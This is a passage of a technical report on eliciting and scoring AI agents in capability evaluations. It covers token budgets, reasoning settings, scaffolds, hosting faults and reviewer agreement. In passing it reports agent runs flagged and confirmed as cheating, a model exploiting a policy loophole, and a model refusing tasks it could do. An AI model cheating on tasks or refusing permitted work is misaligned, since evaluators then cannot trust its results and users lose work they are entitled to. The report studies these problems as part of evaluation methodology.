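A model may solve most of a task but check every step so thoroughly that it runs out of tokens before it can submit. METR gives this as an example of a tradeoff, because checking helps on many tasks. It lists the reverse, submitting an unchecked answer with budget to spare, as a spurious failure, along with choosing a method that the model could have known would take too long. But if the model misjudges its budget in both directions, METR calls the failure real. If someone set the token limit too low by mistake, the run failed because of an infrastructure bug, and the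 model's habits may have had little to do with it.

Someone reading a run has to look at what its checks achieved, because Zhou and colleagues found strings of consecutive checks both in runs that ended with the right answer and in runs that ended with a wrong one. In some runs the checking corrects an error, and in others the model fails the same check again. They also found that repetition and running out of budget don't always go together. On a set of very hard exam questions, an AI reviewer found repetitive cycles in 36.8% of the wrong attempts in the OpenCode scaffold and 39.4% of those in the ZeroClaw scaffold. It found exhausted budgets in 13.0% of OpenCode's wrong attempts and in none of ZeroClaw's, a difference that someone who only counted repetitions would miss.

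The label changes the score. If the evaluator calls the over-careful run spurious, they retry it or even count it as a success, but if they call it a tradeoff, it usually stays a failure.

### How often reviewers agree

If readers disagree about the same run, some of the difference between two teams' scores comes from who did the reading. Several groups have measured how often readers disagree, usually reporting Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most labels are rare. Two people who each randomly label 90% of runs "real" will agree 82% of the time.

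In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for faulty tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. They compared their verdicts with those of a team at Amazon and two AI models. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), people marked where the error began in failed runs of coding agents. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compares a person's labels for what an agent was doing at each step with an AI model's labels. The table's kappas for Kirgis and colleagues are calculated from their published counts.

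| Source | What the reviewers judged | Who they were | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Whether the agent or something outside it caused a failure | Two people | Kappa 0.71 for GitHub, 0.79 for papers |
| Zhou and colleagues | Which of 17 errors occurred in a run | Two people | 86.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | The same | An AI model and people | 88.0% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Whether a task was faulty | Two human teams | 82%, kappa 0.64 |
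| Kirgis and colleagues | The same | GPT-5 and a human team | 72%, kappa 0.44 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The same | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a human team | 80%, kappa 0.60 |
| *Failure as a Process* | Where an error began, its cause and its course | Two people, both correcting an AI draft | Kappa 0.78 to 0.94 |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | Whether a step contained reasoning, or planning | An AI model and a person | Kappa 0.14 and 0.22 |

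None of these reviewers used METR's categories, so agreement on those is still unknown. Li and colleagues asked the most similar question, and their two annotators agreed fairly well. But both had years of experience in computing, and the second had practised on separate examples first. In a pilot, before the team had refined its written definitions, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4. The GitHub discussions also sometimes included the eventual repair, which makes a cause much easier to identify than from a raw transcript. Two evaluators just starting on a new model without shared definitions would probably agree less.

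The very high figures in *Failure as a Process* may also be inflated. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and both people then reviewed that draft against the transcript, so they could easily both have accepted a plausible mistake in it. The lowest figures are rough because they come from just 56 steps in eight transcripts.

AI reviewers in the airline study judged more of the 50 benchmark tasks faulty than human reviewers did. GPT-5 flagged 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, whereas Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25. GPT-5 missed only two of those 25 and Sonnet missed one, which makes the models useful for a first pass. However, the human reviewers started from a list that the models had produced, so the two sets of verdicts aren't fully independent. Similarly, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, an AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and human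 reviewers confirmed 14.

### Crediting the model with the evaluator's work

An evaluator who patches failures generously can also overestimate a model. Suppose a model finds a weak login page but leaves a quotation mark out of its attack, and the evaluator adds it and lets the run continue. It is fair to count the success if the model makes this mistake all the time and a small change to the scaffold would prevent it. But if the evaluator had also told the model which page to attack, the evaluator would have done the difficult part. METR's *Resources* acknowledges that its procedure will overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious.

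The three remedies METR allows for a spurious failure are not equally risky. With a rerun, the model has to do the whole task itself. A patch leaves some human work in the result. Counting the run as a success is the riskiest, because it assumes the model would have managed everything after the point where it failed. If five steps remained and the model had an 80% chance at each, it would have finished only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), but the evaluator gives it full credit. The METR guidelines are also inconsistent about real failures. They tell evaluators not to correct these on the test set, but the step-by-step instructions let a team decide, while working on the dev set, to patch over them on both sets.

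Even careful reviewers push scores upwards if they examine only failures. When METR read failed runs from an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed abilities that the agent didn't have. Removing seven such tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this a "highly biased procedure" because no one had looked for tasks that were unfairly easy. GPT-5's estimate also rose by 28%, so the comparison between the two models didn't change. METR had checked successful runs for cheating, and scoring the 14 confirmed cases as failures had lowered the estimate by about an hour.

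The airline study is a more extreme case. Kirgis and colleagues measured how many tasks an agent solved on all five attempts. The average over 13 agents was 20.8% on the full set of 50 tasks and 40.0% after they removed the 25 they judged faulty, and they concluded that the benchmark had understated the agents' ability by about half. But the agents reliably solved about ten tasks in both cases (20.8% of 50 is 10.4, and 40% of 25 is 10), so the score doubled because the number of tasks halved. That correction is right if the removed tasks were impossible to pass, and many of them did have plain errors, such as a customer's date of birth that differed between the database and the answer key. However, the search for faulty tasks started with those that nearly every agent failed. Any sound task that reviewers removed from that group by mistake was probably hard, and removing it would also have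 raised the score.

Dropping individual runs can inflate a score, as may have happened in METR's DeepSeek-V3 evaluation. METR ignored runs that ended in a server error, but noted that the agent had probably caused some of those errors itself by working carelessly.

Sometimes it isn't clear that a run failed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, which solved the customer's problem but failed the test. An evaluator interested in resourcefulness might overrule the scoring program, but one interested in policy compliance would not.

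METR's rules deliberately bias scores upwards. Evaluators may repair spurious failures fairly freely, but they may alter a task that looks too easy only if there is a clear bug or a new human attempt shows that it is easier than the original attempt suggested. This is reasonable for a safety test, which aims to include abilities that other people could soon elicit. But it also makes the final score depend heavily on how generous the evaluator was, so a team should report the score before and after patching. Where possible, the team should build the fix into the scaffold and rerun all the tasks, including those the model had already solved. This prevents the evaluator from helping with individual tasks, and the score will reflect any harm the fix does on other tasks.

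## Which settings of a standard run lower scores unnoticed?

Reading failed runs exposes many faults, but some settings lower a score without leaving anything odd in the transcript. For example, a model with its reasoning switched off still answers. These settings are the easiest part of an elicitor's knowledge to write down, because each has a name and a value. A good default would permanently solve the problem for some of them, but for others the right value changes with each model, and software can at most warn the user.

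### Token budgets

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and Irregular, a security company, each reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. The limits were 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both used software that condenses old parts of the conversation so that long runs fit in the context window. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

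AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar data for ten models on 71 of AISI's hacking tasks. The models range from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings at about 5.4 points each, and the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens.

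A low token limit lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI expects the best recent models to have an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that are roughly 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours long with 50 million.

The UK AI Security Institute still uses the 2.5-million-token limit to track this trend. The limit keeps the models comparable, and without it they succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. Those are good reasons to use it for tracking, but a newcomer who copied it into a risk assessment would greatly understate what the models can do. On two simulated networks, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the institute notes that the operator needed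 no particular technical skill to do this.

Outside hacking, the benefit of higher limits varies a lot. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five other benchmarks, comparing their own high limits with the highest that published evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
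| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual limits are already high. AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%, so using the usual FrontierMath limit on software tasks would lower scores considerably.

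These runs also allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. In Inspect's default agent, a wrong submission or a full context window ends the run, even if tokens remain. An evaluator who raises only the token limit may therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that the model cannot score higher.

### How to check for a plateau

An evaluator can test whether the budget was large enough without running everything again at several limits. They run the test once with a high limit and record how many tokens the model had used when it first got each task right. For any smaller limit *t*, the score would have been

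score(*t*) = runs that succeeded within *t* tokens ÷ all runs.

They then plot this score against *t* on a logarithmic axis. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, considers such after-the-fact limits the most credible evidence on budgets because each run is compared with itself. The method assumes the model would have behaved the same way under the smaller limit, which may be false if the scaffold shows the model how much budget remains.

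McFadyen and colleagues turn the end of the curve into a number:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as a plateau. If a model scores 38.5% by 5 million tokens and 40% by 10 million, growth is 1.5 ÷ log₁₀(2), or about 5, so the curve is still rising.

On a small test, that verdict can depend on one run. Twelve FrontierMath problems with five attempts each make 60 runs, and a single success in the second half of the budget produces a growth figure of 5.5. With 500 runs, one late success gives 0.7 and two give 1.3. Evaluators should therefore check the number of late successes as well as the growth figure.

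If the curve is still rising at the token limit, the score is only a lower bound, and the evaluator should raise the limit or report the score as a lower bound. A flat curve means more tokens in the same setup would not help much, though a different scaffold still might. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, the curves of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview flattened. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet could not get any further, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

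Counting the runs that hit the token limit can give a misleading picture of how much the limit lowers scores. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government institutes in which one unnamed model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference, apparently because the model was using its tokens unproductively. A second model rarely reached the limit because it usually gave up first.

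A harness could plot the curve after every test and print a warning if it is still rising. This check stays the same even though the right budget changes with each model, so it could be a permanent default. AISI is working on something similar, which it calls "minimum informative budgets".

Acting on the warning costs money. AISI's runs averaged about $10 at the 50 million limit, so five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost around $5,000. To avoid overspending, AISI suggests finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a larger budget, the model may still solve more tasks, but at a higher cost per success. The method is therefore better for estimating what an attack would cost than for finding the most a model can do.

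### Reasoning effort

Most current models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can usually set how much or leave it at the provider's default. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* documentation lists the default as medium for OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1, none for GPT-5.1, and high for GPT-5 pro. Changing only the model's name from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in a script that relied on the default would therefore have switched reasoning off. Starace's GAIA tests also ran with reasoning off because no one had specified a setting. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) recommended high effort when intelligence matters more than speed, and every result in its table used high effort.

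This problem is disappearing. OpenAI's current documentation lists medium as the default reasoning setting for GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra returns an error if asked for no reasoning, which is much easier to notice than a low score. But medium is still well below the top setting. Providers choose defaults for customers who also care about speed and price, so evaluators who want a model's full ability have to choose the setting themselves.

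The highest setting isn't always best either. McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per reply because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. The research group Epoch AI uses each model's best score across effort settings and hosts in its index of model capabilities. This avoids guessing the right value, but picking the luckiest result biases scores somewhat upward.

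A setting can also fail to reach the model. In an essay on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI describes running the open model gpt-oss 120B at three levels of effort through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. One host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the setting correctly, and the model performed the same there at all three levels. An evaluator who tried only one level would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

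Hidden reasoning also counts towards a reply's token limit. A model can reach the limit before it writes any visible text, and the harness may then mark the empty answer wrong. OpenAI advises people to reserve at least 25,000 tokens at first, but gpt-oss 120B needed more than 32,000 for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. OpenAI's API labels replies cut off by the limit as incomplete and gives the reason, so a harness can easily count them and warn the evaluator.

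### Reasoning lost between tool calls

In many scaffolds, each new request in a ReAct loop contains the earlier messages and tool results but not the earlier reasoning. The model then has to work out its plan again from what remains, and nothing in the log looks wrong.

MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI developer, tested its M2 model with its earlier reasoning kept and with it removed. M2 scored 87 with the reasoning and 64 without it on the customer service benchmark τ²-bench, and 44.0 and 31.4 on the web research benchmark BrowseComp. The gap was smaller on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, at 69.4 and 67.2, perhaps because the agent can look at the code again, though MiniMax doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI's Chat Completions, a common programming interface, has no standard way to send reasoning back, so a newcomer who connects M2 through it gets the lower scores.

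MiniMax sells access to an interface that keeps the reasoning, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. However, the coding company Cursor found a similar result with OpenAI's Codex, where dropping the reasoning lowered performance by 30%, according to a summary by ZenML.

Providers can fix part of this with a better default. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 ignore reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation by default, and only some of them allow this to be changed. GPT-5.6 models use that reasoning by default. But since GPT-6.2, the API has also discarded reasoning if the scaffold edits anything before it, for example by shortening an old tool result. Shortening old results is a sensible way to save space with other models, so a scaffold that an expert tuned for last year's model could now lower a newer model's score. OpenAI reports each removal and its cause in a field of the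 reply, which a harness could use to warn the user.

### Unfamiliar tool formats

Developers train models to use tools in particular formats. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz of Cursor, explains that OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, which list the lines to remove and add, whereas Anthropic trains its models to replace one string of text with another. Both companies' models can use either format, but the unfamiliar one takes more reasoning and leads to more mistakes. Heule and Katz don't give a figure for this effect. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds, which changes tools and prompts together, moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, so the format alone probably accounts for less.

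A missing tool can greatly increase token use even when the model finds a workaround. Seah and colleagues removed the Python tool in some hacking tasks but left Python installed, and the models often found another way to run it. Scores fell only modestly, but on InterCode one model used about 13 times as many tokens as before and the other about 120 times as many. Under a tight token limit, that increase could easily turn successes into failures.

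A harness can choose the right format automatically if someone maintains a list of which format suits each model. The list needs a new entry for every model family, and Cursor spends weeks adapting its scaffold to each new model. Cursor also tracks the error rate for each combination of tool and model, and raises an alert when it rises above the usual level. An evaluation team could do the same, although a new model has no usual level to compare with.

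### Hosting providers

Copies of the same open model hosted by different companies don't always perform alike. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer tried to run Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a popular program for serving models. In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls and the vLLM copy produced 218.

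There were few valid tool calls mainly because the marker that tells the model to start its reply was missing, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also inserted stray code where an earlier message was empty, and it rejected some usable tool calls because their labels had a slightly unusual form. Even with these faults, 3,997 of the 4,000 requests returned some reply, so an evaluator watching for crashes would have seen almost none. After repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

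Epoch AI found other faults when it ran several open models through different hosts. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, some allowed shorter replies than they advertised, and some refused requests because of heavy traffic. Epoch AI scored these errors as failures to show their effect, which it does not do in its normal evaluations. A harness that retries failed requests and never counts them against the model prevents them from lowering scores, but cut-off answers are harder to catch because they can look like ordinary wrong ones.

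Hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. This is unfortunate for evaluators, who want to test new models quickly. A developer's own service is a useful reference, but teams may be unwilling to send it their private tasks.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between the company's own service and those of other hosts. Moonshot traced a significant share of odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Its own service now fixes these settings whenever the model reasons, so users cannot get them wrong. The service also checks that users send the reasoning back.

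Sampling settings don't always matter so much. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread no larger than it saw from repeated runs. In the government exercise, higher temperatures clearly worsened one model's performance and had little effect on the other's.

Moonshot has designed six checks for other hosts and published all of them except a programming test. The checks take about 15 hours on two large servers. The evaluation framework EvalScope includes an earlier version that compares a host's tool calls with Moonshot's, so a newcomer can run it without knowing what might be wrong. The comparison works only for Kimi models. Other developers would have to publish their own reference results and update them with each release.

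### Full context windows and refusals

When a long run fills the context window, a scaffold can end the run, delete old messages or replace them with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues set Inspect's summarising option to trigger at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among their models. Turning summarising on by default would probably help most newcomers. The quality of the summary may not matter much, since Heule and Katz saw a negligible difference when they tried a more expensive model for writing summaries.

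Scaffolds also truncate individual tool results that are too long. In the government exercise, this happened to 7.4% of one model's Python results and 1.7% of the other's. Seah and colleagues did not measure how many tasks the models failed as a result. Software can count the truncated results, but someone has to read the transcript to see whether the missing text mattered.

Refusals lower a score because most scoring programs count them as wrong answers. If a model refuses 10% of questions and gets 60% of the rest right, it scores 54%. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how AISI gave refusals a separate grade and reported accuracy both on all questions and on those the model attempted. The second figure can be too high if the model refuses mostly hard questions, but a large gap between the two is a clear warning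 that refusals are lowering the score.

A harness could report both figures by default. OpenAI's API also flags replies that a content filter stopped, so those are easy to count. Refusals in the model's own words need an AI grader or a person to recognise them, and they aren't always about safety. One model that Heule and Katz tested began refusing tasks as its context window filled up, saying they seemed too big. They reduced the problem by changing the prompt, but only after someone noticed that the model was refusing work it could do.

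## When does a default harness do as well as a tuned one?

Even when every setting is right, the scaffold might limit a model's performance. Commercial coding tools offer one way to check, because Anthropic has tuned Claude Code to its own models and OpenAI has done the same with Codex. An evaluator might expect those models to do much better in these tools than in a general-purpose loop.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

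In February 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its time-horizon tasks. Neither commercial tool produced a significantly longer time horizon than METR's own general scaffolds, which were a ReAct loop for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, the model proposes and rates several commands at each step. Earlier tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major improvement either.

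METR reports the comparison as a share of bootstrap samples, which are datasets made by drawing at random, with repetition, from the real one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced METR's time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) drew task families, then tasks, then runs, and recomputed the result 10,000 times. If one scaffold wins in nearly all samples, its lead probably doesn't depend on a few lucky tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was usually ahead, but it would have needed to win about 97.5% for the difference to be significant by the common standard.

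These percentages don't give the size of the difference, and METR's measurements are imprecise. In January 2026, METR (2026) put its error bars at a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for models like Opus 4.5 that were becoming too capable for its tasks. Comparisons between models are a bit more precise, and comparisons between scaffolds presumably are too. Suppose the 95% interval for the ratio of two scaffolds' time horizons spans a factor of 1.5 in each direction. The 14.5% would then mean that GPT-5's horizon was about 20% shorter in Codex than in Triframe. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code could be up to 50% better than ReAct, or a third worse, without METR detecting a difference. The result is good evidence against a dramatic gain from the developers' tools, but METR could easily have missed a moderate one.

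The comparison also took some expert work. METR added messages showing the agents how many tokens they had left, and made the software retry requests that timed out. It then read transcripts from tasks where the commercial tools had done much worse than its own scaffolds. In some, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. Claude Code's results were still rising at the limit of 8 million tokens, but a new run with 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

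METR also notes that its connections to the commercial tools were still rough. It thought the agents could do moderately better with small changes, such as a prompt that discourages giving up early. It also notes that it tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may suit the Codex tool better. METR doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but this is a fairly loose bound.

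The transcripts suggest that tools tuned to these models gave no clear advantage because they suited the task less well. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

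METR's scaffolds are also better than what many newcomers would start with. METR developed them on a separate set of tasks and doesn't use the same one for every model. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. A team that used a single scaffold for both would probably have underestimated one of them.

### Elicitation that comes with the model

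A simple loop can do well partly because the developer's training has already drawn out much of the model's capability. In March 2024, METR tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or building a small web service, using a basic scaffold with only Bash and Python. The raw model, which had learned only to predict text, succeeded 5% of the time. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training to follow instructions, succeeded 30% of the time. METR calculated the gain from unrounded rates as 26 points, about as much as it found from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

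METR then tried to improve on the basic scaffold by adding tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. At each step, the agent also proposed eight actions, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. Together these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Each score had a margin of error of 6 points. If the errors are independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points, and a 16-point gain would matter in a safety test.

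METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 26-point estimate may be too high. The 8-point estimate may be too low, because METR had limited access for fine-tuning and left many obvious techniques untried. Developers also train their models for useful work, so there may be more left to gain on dangerous tasks they have not optimised for.

METR also ran GPT-4 in two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold. The LangChain agent did worse even with METR's code for handling long outputs and slow commands, and it did very poorly without that code. Two implementations of ReAct can give quite different scores.

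### Minimal scaffolds in late 2026

Developers now train models much more heavily to work as agents, which should leave less for a scaffold to do. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested this on 30 tasks from MLE-bench, which has agents build machine learning systems and ranks their entries against human ones. Their simple agent, Malena, works in one long session. It can read and write files, run commands, and use small tools to submit entries, manage background jobs and check the time left. Whenever it stops early, the scaffold prompts it to continue.

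Malena did at least as well as four published harnesses with every frontier model tested, although the other harnesses use more elaborate methods, such as search trees and teams of agents. Each comparison used the same model, hardware and 24-hour limit. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, a harness called MLEvolve did better than Malena on average, though the margins of error overlapped.

Brilliantov and colleagues also changed one part at a time. The largest gain came from letting the model explore the data and run its own code instead of writing a whole program in a chat reply. Additions to Malena brought no significant gain. On a subset of 14 tasks, Malena won medals in 55.7% of runs, compared with 45.2% when a prompt encouraged it to delegate work to other agents and 33.3% when three copies worked in parallel and could message each other.

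This is strong evidence that harness complexity alone does little for frontier models on these tasks. But the researchers designed Malena and ran the rival harnesses as released, so some of those harnesses may have needed retuning for newer models. Malena is also more than a bare default, because it includes a message telling the agent to continue, the same kind of fix as the one in Inspect's ReAct agent. Without that message, the agent might stop after one hour of the 24 it is allowed.

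Results on software tasks are similar. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites a reported score of about 74% on SWE-bench Verified for mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines that gives the model only a command line. That is well above the 62.2% that Pimpale and colleagues treated as strong elicitation in early 2025, although the newer score comes from a better model. The study suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that success rises with scaffold complexity and then levels off.

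*Harness as a Language* (2026) reports that a minimal but flexible loop can reproduce features of specialised harnesses, such as memory and self-improvement, through prompting. An elicitor using such a loop may write less code but still has to write the prompts and know what to ask for. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), however, cites a test of very small models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, in which a minimal command-line scaffold could do worse than a plain prompt.

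### Scaffold effects across many benchmarks

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about general-purpose scaffolds. They analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of benchmarks. Many of the models ran both in a general scaffold, where the model takes every action by writing Python code, and in one made for the benchmark. Most of the specialised scaffolds raised accuracy, though some used many more tokens. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

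Predicting each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the name of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the name of the model.

That finding is easy to overstate, because more capable models usually cost more to run, so controlling for cost also removes some of the difference between models. The result also depends on the baseline, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. Specialised scaffolds look better when the general scaffold is weaker. Different baselines may explain why Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of the leaderboard's benchmarks, while METR found no advantage for Claude Code over its own ReAct loop, though the tasks also differed.

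Gundlach and colleagues also found, more usefully for evaluators, that a scaffold can help one model and hurt another. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, a specialised research scaffold made some models more accurate and others less so. But on a benchmark of scientific programming, a scaffold with a step for debugging its own code made every model cheaper and more accurate. They recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result when measuring a model's maximum ability. An evaluator who can run only one has to guess whether its effect will differ between models on their benchmark.

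### The ready-made GAIA agent

Starace's June 2026 GAIA study is a more direct test of what a newcomer would get. One of its three scaffolds was the unmodified ReAct agent that comes with the ready-made GAIA evaluation for Inspect. In another, the model plans the work, carries out each part and then reviews its progress. In the third, the model writes a full plan before it gets any tools and then follows it. Five models attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times each.

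The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold. A software defect ruined some of the Anthropic models' runs, so the last two columns show the difference on the harder questions, first with those runs left out and then with them counted as failures.

| Model | Easier questions, faulty runs left out | Harder questions, faulty runs left out | Harder questions, faulty runs counted as failures |
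|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ready-made agent and 84% in the scaffold with a review step, a gap of 28 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Within the Claude family, this was true on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the most capable model gained the most. GPT-5.5 scored nearly the same in all three scaffolds. The study doesn't support the idea that scaffolds generally matter less as models improve, or that they always matter more.

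The 28-point gap is uncertain because Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own programming library could not read, which made the request fail. This happened mainly in the two more structured scaffolds. If the failures were random, excluding the affected runs is the right correction. But the error came from a tool for fetching web pages, so questions that need a lot of web research may have triggered it more often. If those questions were also harder, excluding them makes the structured scaffolds look too good. A cautious estimate of the gap for Opus 4.7 is 14 to 28 points.

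The scaffolds also had different tools. The ready-made agent had to operate a browser itself, whereas the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better tools rather than planning or review. This is a serious problem for anyone comparing kinds of loop, but it matters less to an evaluation team, because a newcomer who accepts the default agent also accepts its tools. All the models also ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made a separate planning step more valuable.

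More structure sometimes lowered scores. Haiku 4.5 got 22.6% of the easier questions right when it had to plan everything first. That was 23 points below its best scaffold if faulty runs count as failures. On the same questions, Opus 4.7 did best with the default scaffold, a ready-made agent, scoring 83%. That result would have given an evaluator good reason to keep the default for the harder questions, where it was Opus's worst scaffold.

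### New kinds of model

A default harness can work poorly with a model unlike those it was built for, as seems to have happened with the first reasoning models. In 2024, METR tested most models in a basic scaffold called Modular, which resembles ReAct. According to Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 seemed to struggle in Modular with using tools, responding to feedback and generally acting as agents, so METR gave both models other scaffolds.

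When METR first evaluated o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, neither did better than the best public model it had tested. But METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A little work on the scaffold had already raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR ran out of time with the models. A team that had run only the default scaffold would have got a lower score and had less reason to suspect that it was too low.

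Some of the difficulty may have come from a change in how models fail. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs by a 2023 GPT-4 model and 32 by o1. GPT-4 repeated a failed action in 12 runs, compared with 2 for o1, but o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the two models failed on different tasks, and o1's were harder. Still, a scaffold that broke GPT-4 out of loops would have done little for o1, which most often failed by abandoning the task too early.

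METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tailoring scaffolding to o1, and about the same on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every other model in the paper used the same scaffolding with minor changes at most. o1's time horizon was about 39 minutes, compared with 29 for the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues list only one scaffold for each model, so these figures don't show how much of o1's lead came from the tailoring. They describe their results as a reasonable lower bound and say that good elicitation can make a very large difference.

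The work on these models later became part of METR's standard tools. METR built Triframe for o1-preview, but it also suited reasoning models more generally, and in early 2026 GPT-5 still did better in it than in ReAct. A newcomer who picks Triframe today benefits from what experts learned in 2024, while someone who tested o1-preview in its first week had no such default.

### Models trained in a different scaffold

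An open model can also become adapted to the scaffold its developer trained it in. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested six models on SWE-bench Verified, running each in four scaffolds. Four were open models fine-tuned for programming, and the other two were the general models they were based on. Most public data for this kind of fine-tuning comes from a scaffold called OpenHands, and two of the four fine-tuned models had trained in it.

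| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 8.0% | 18.4% | 23.2% | 29.0% |
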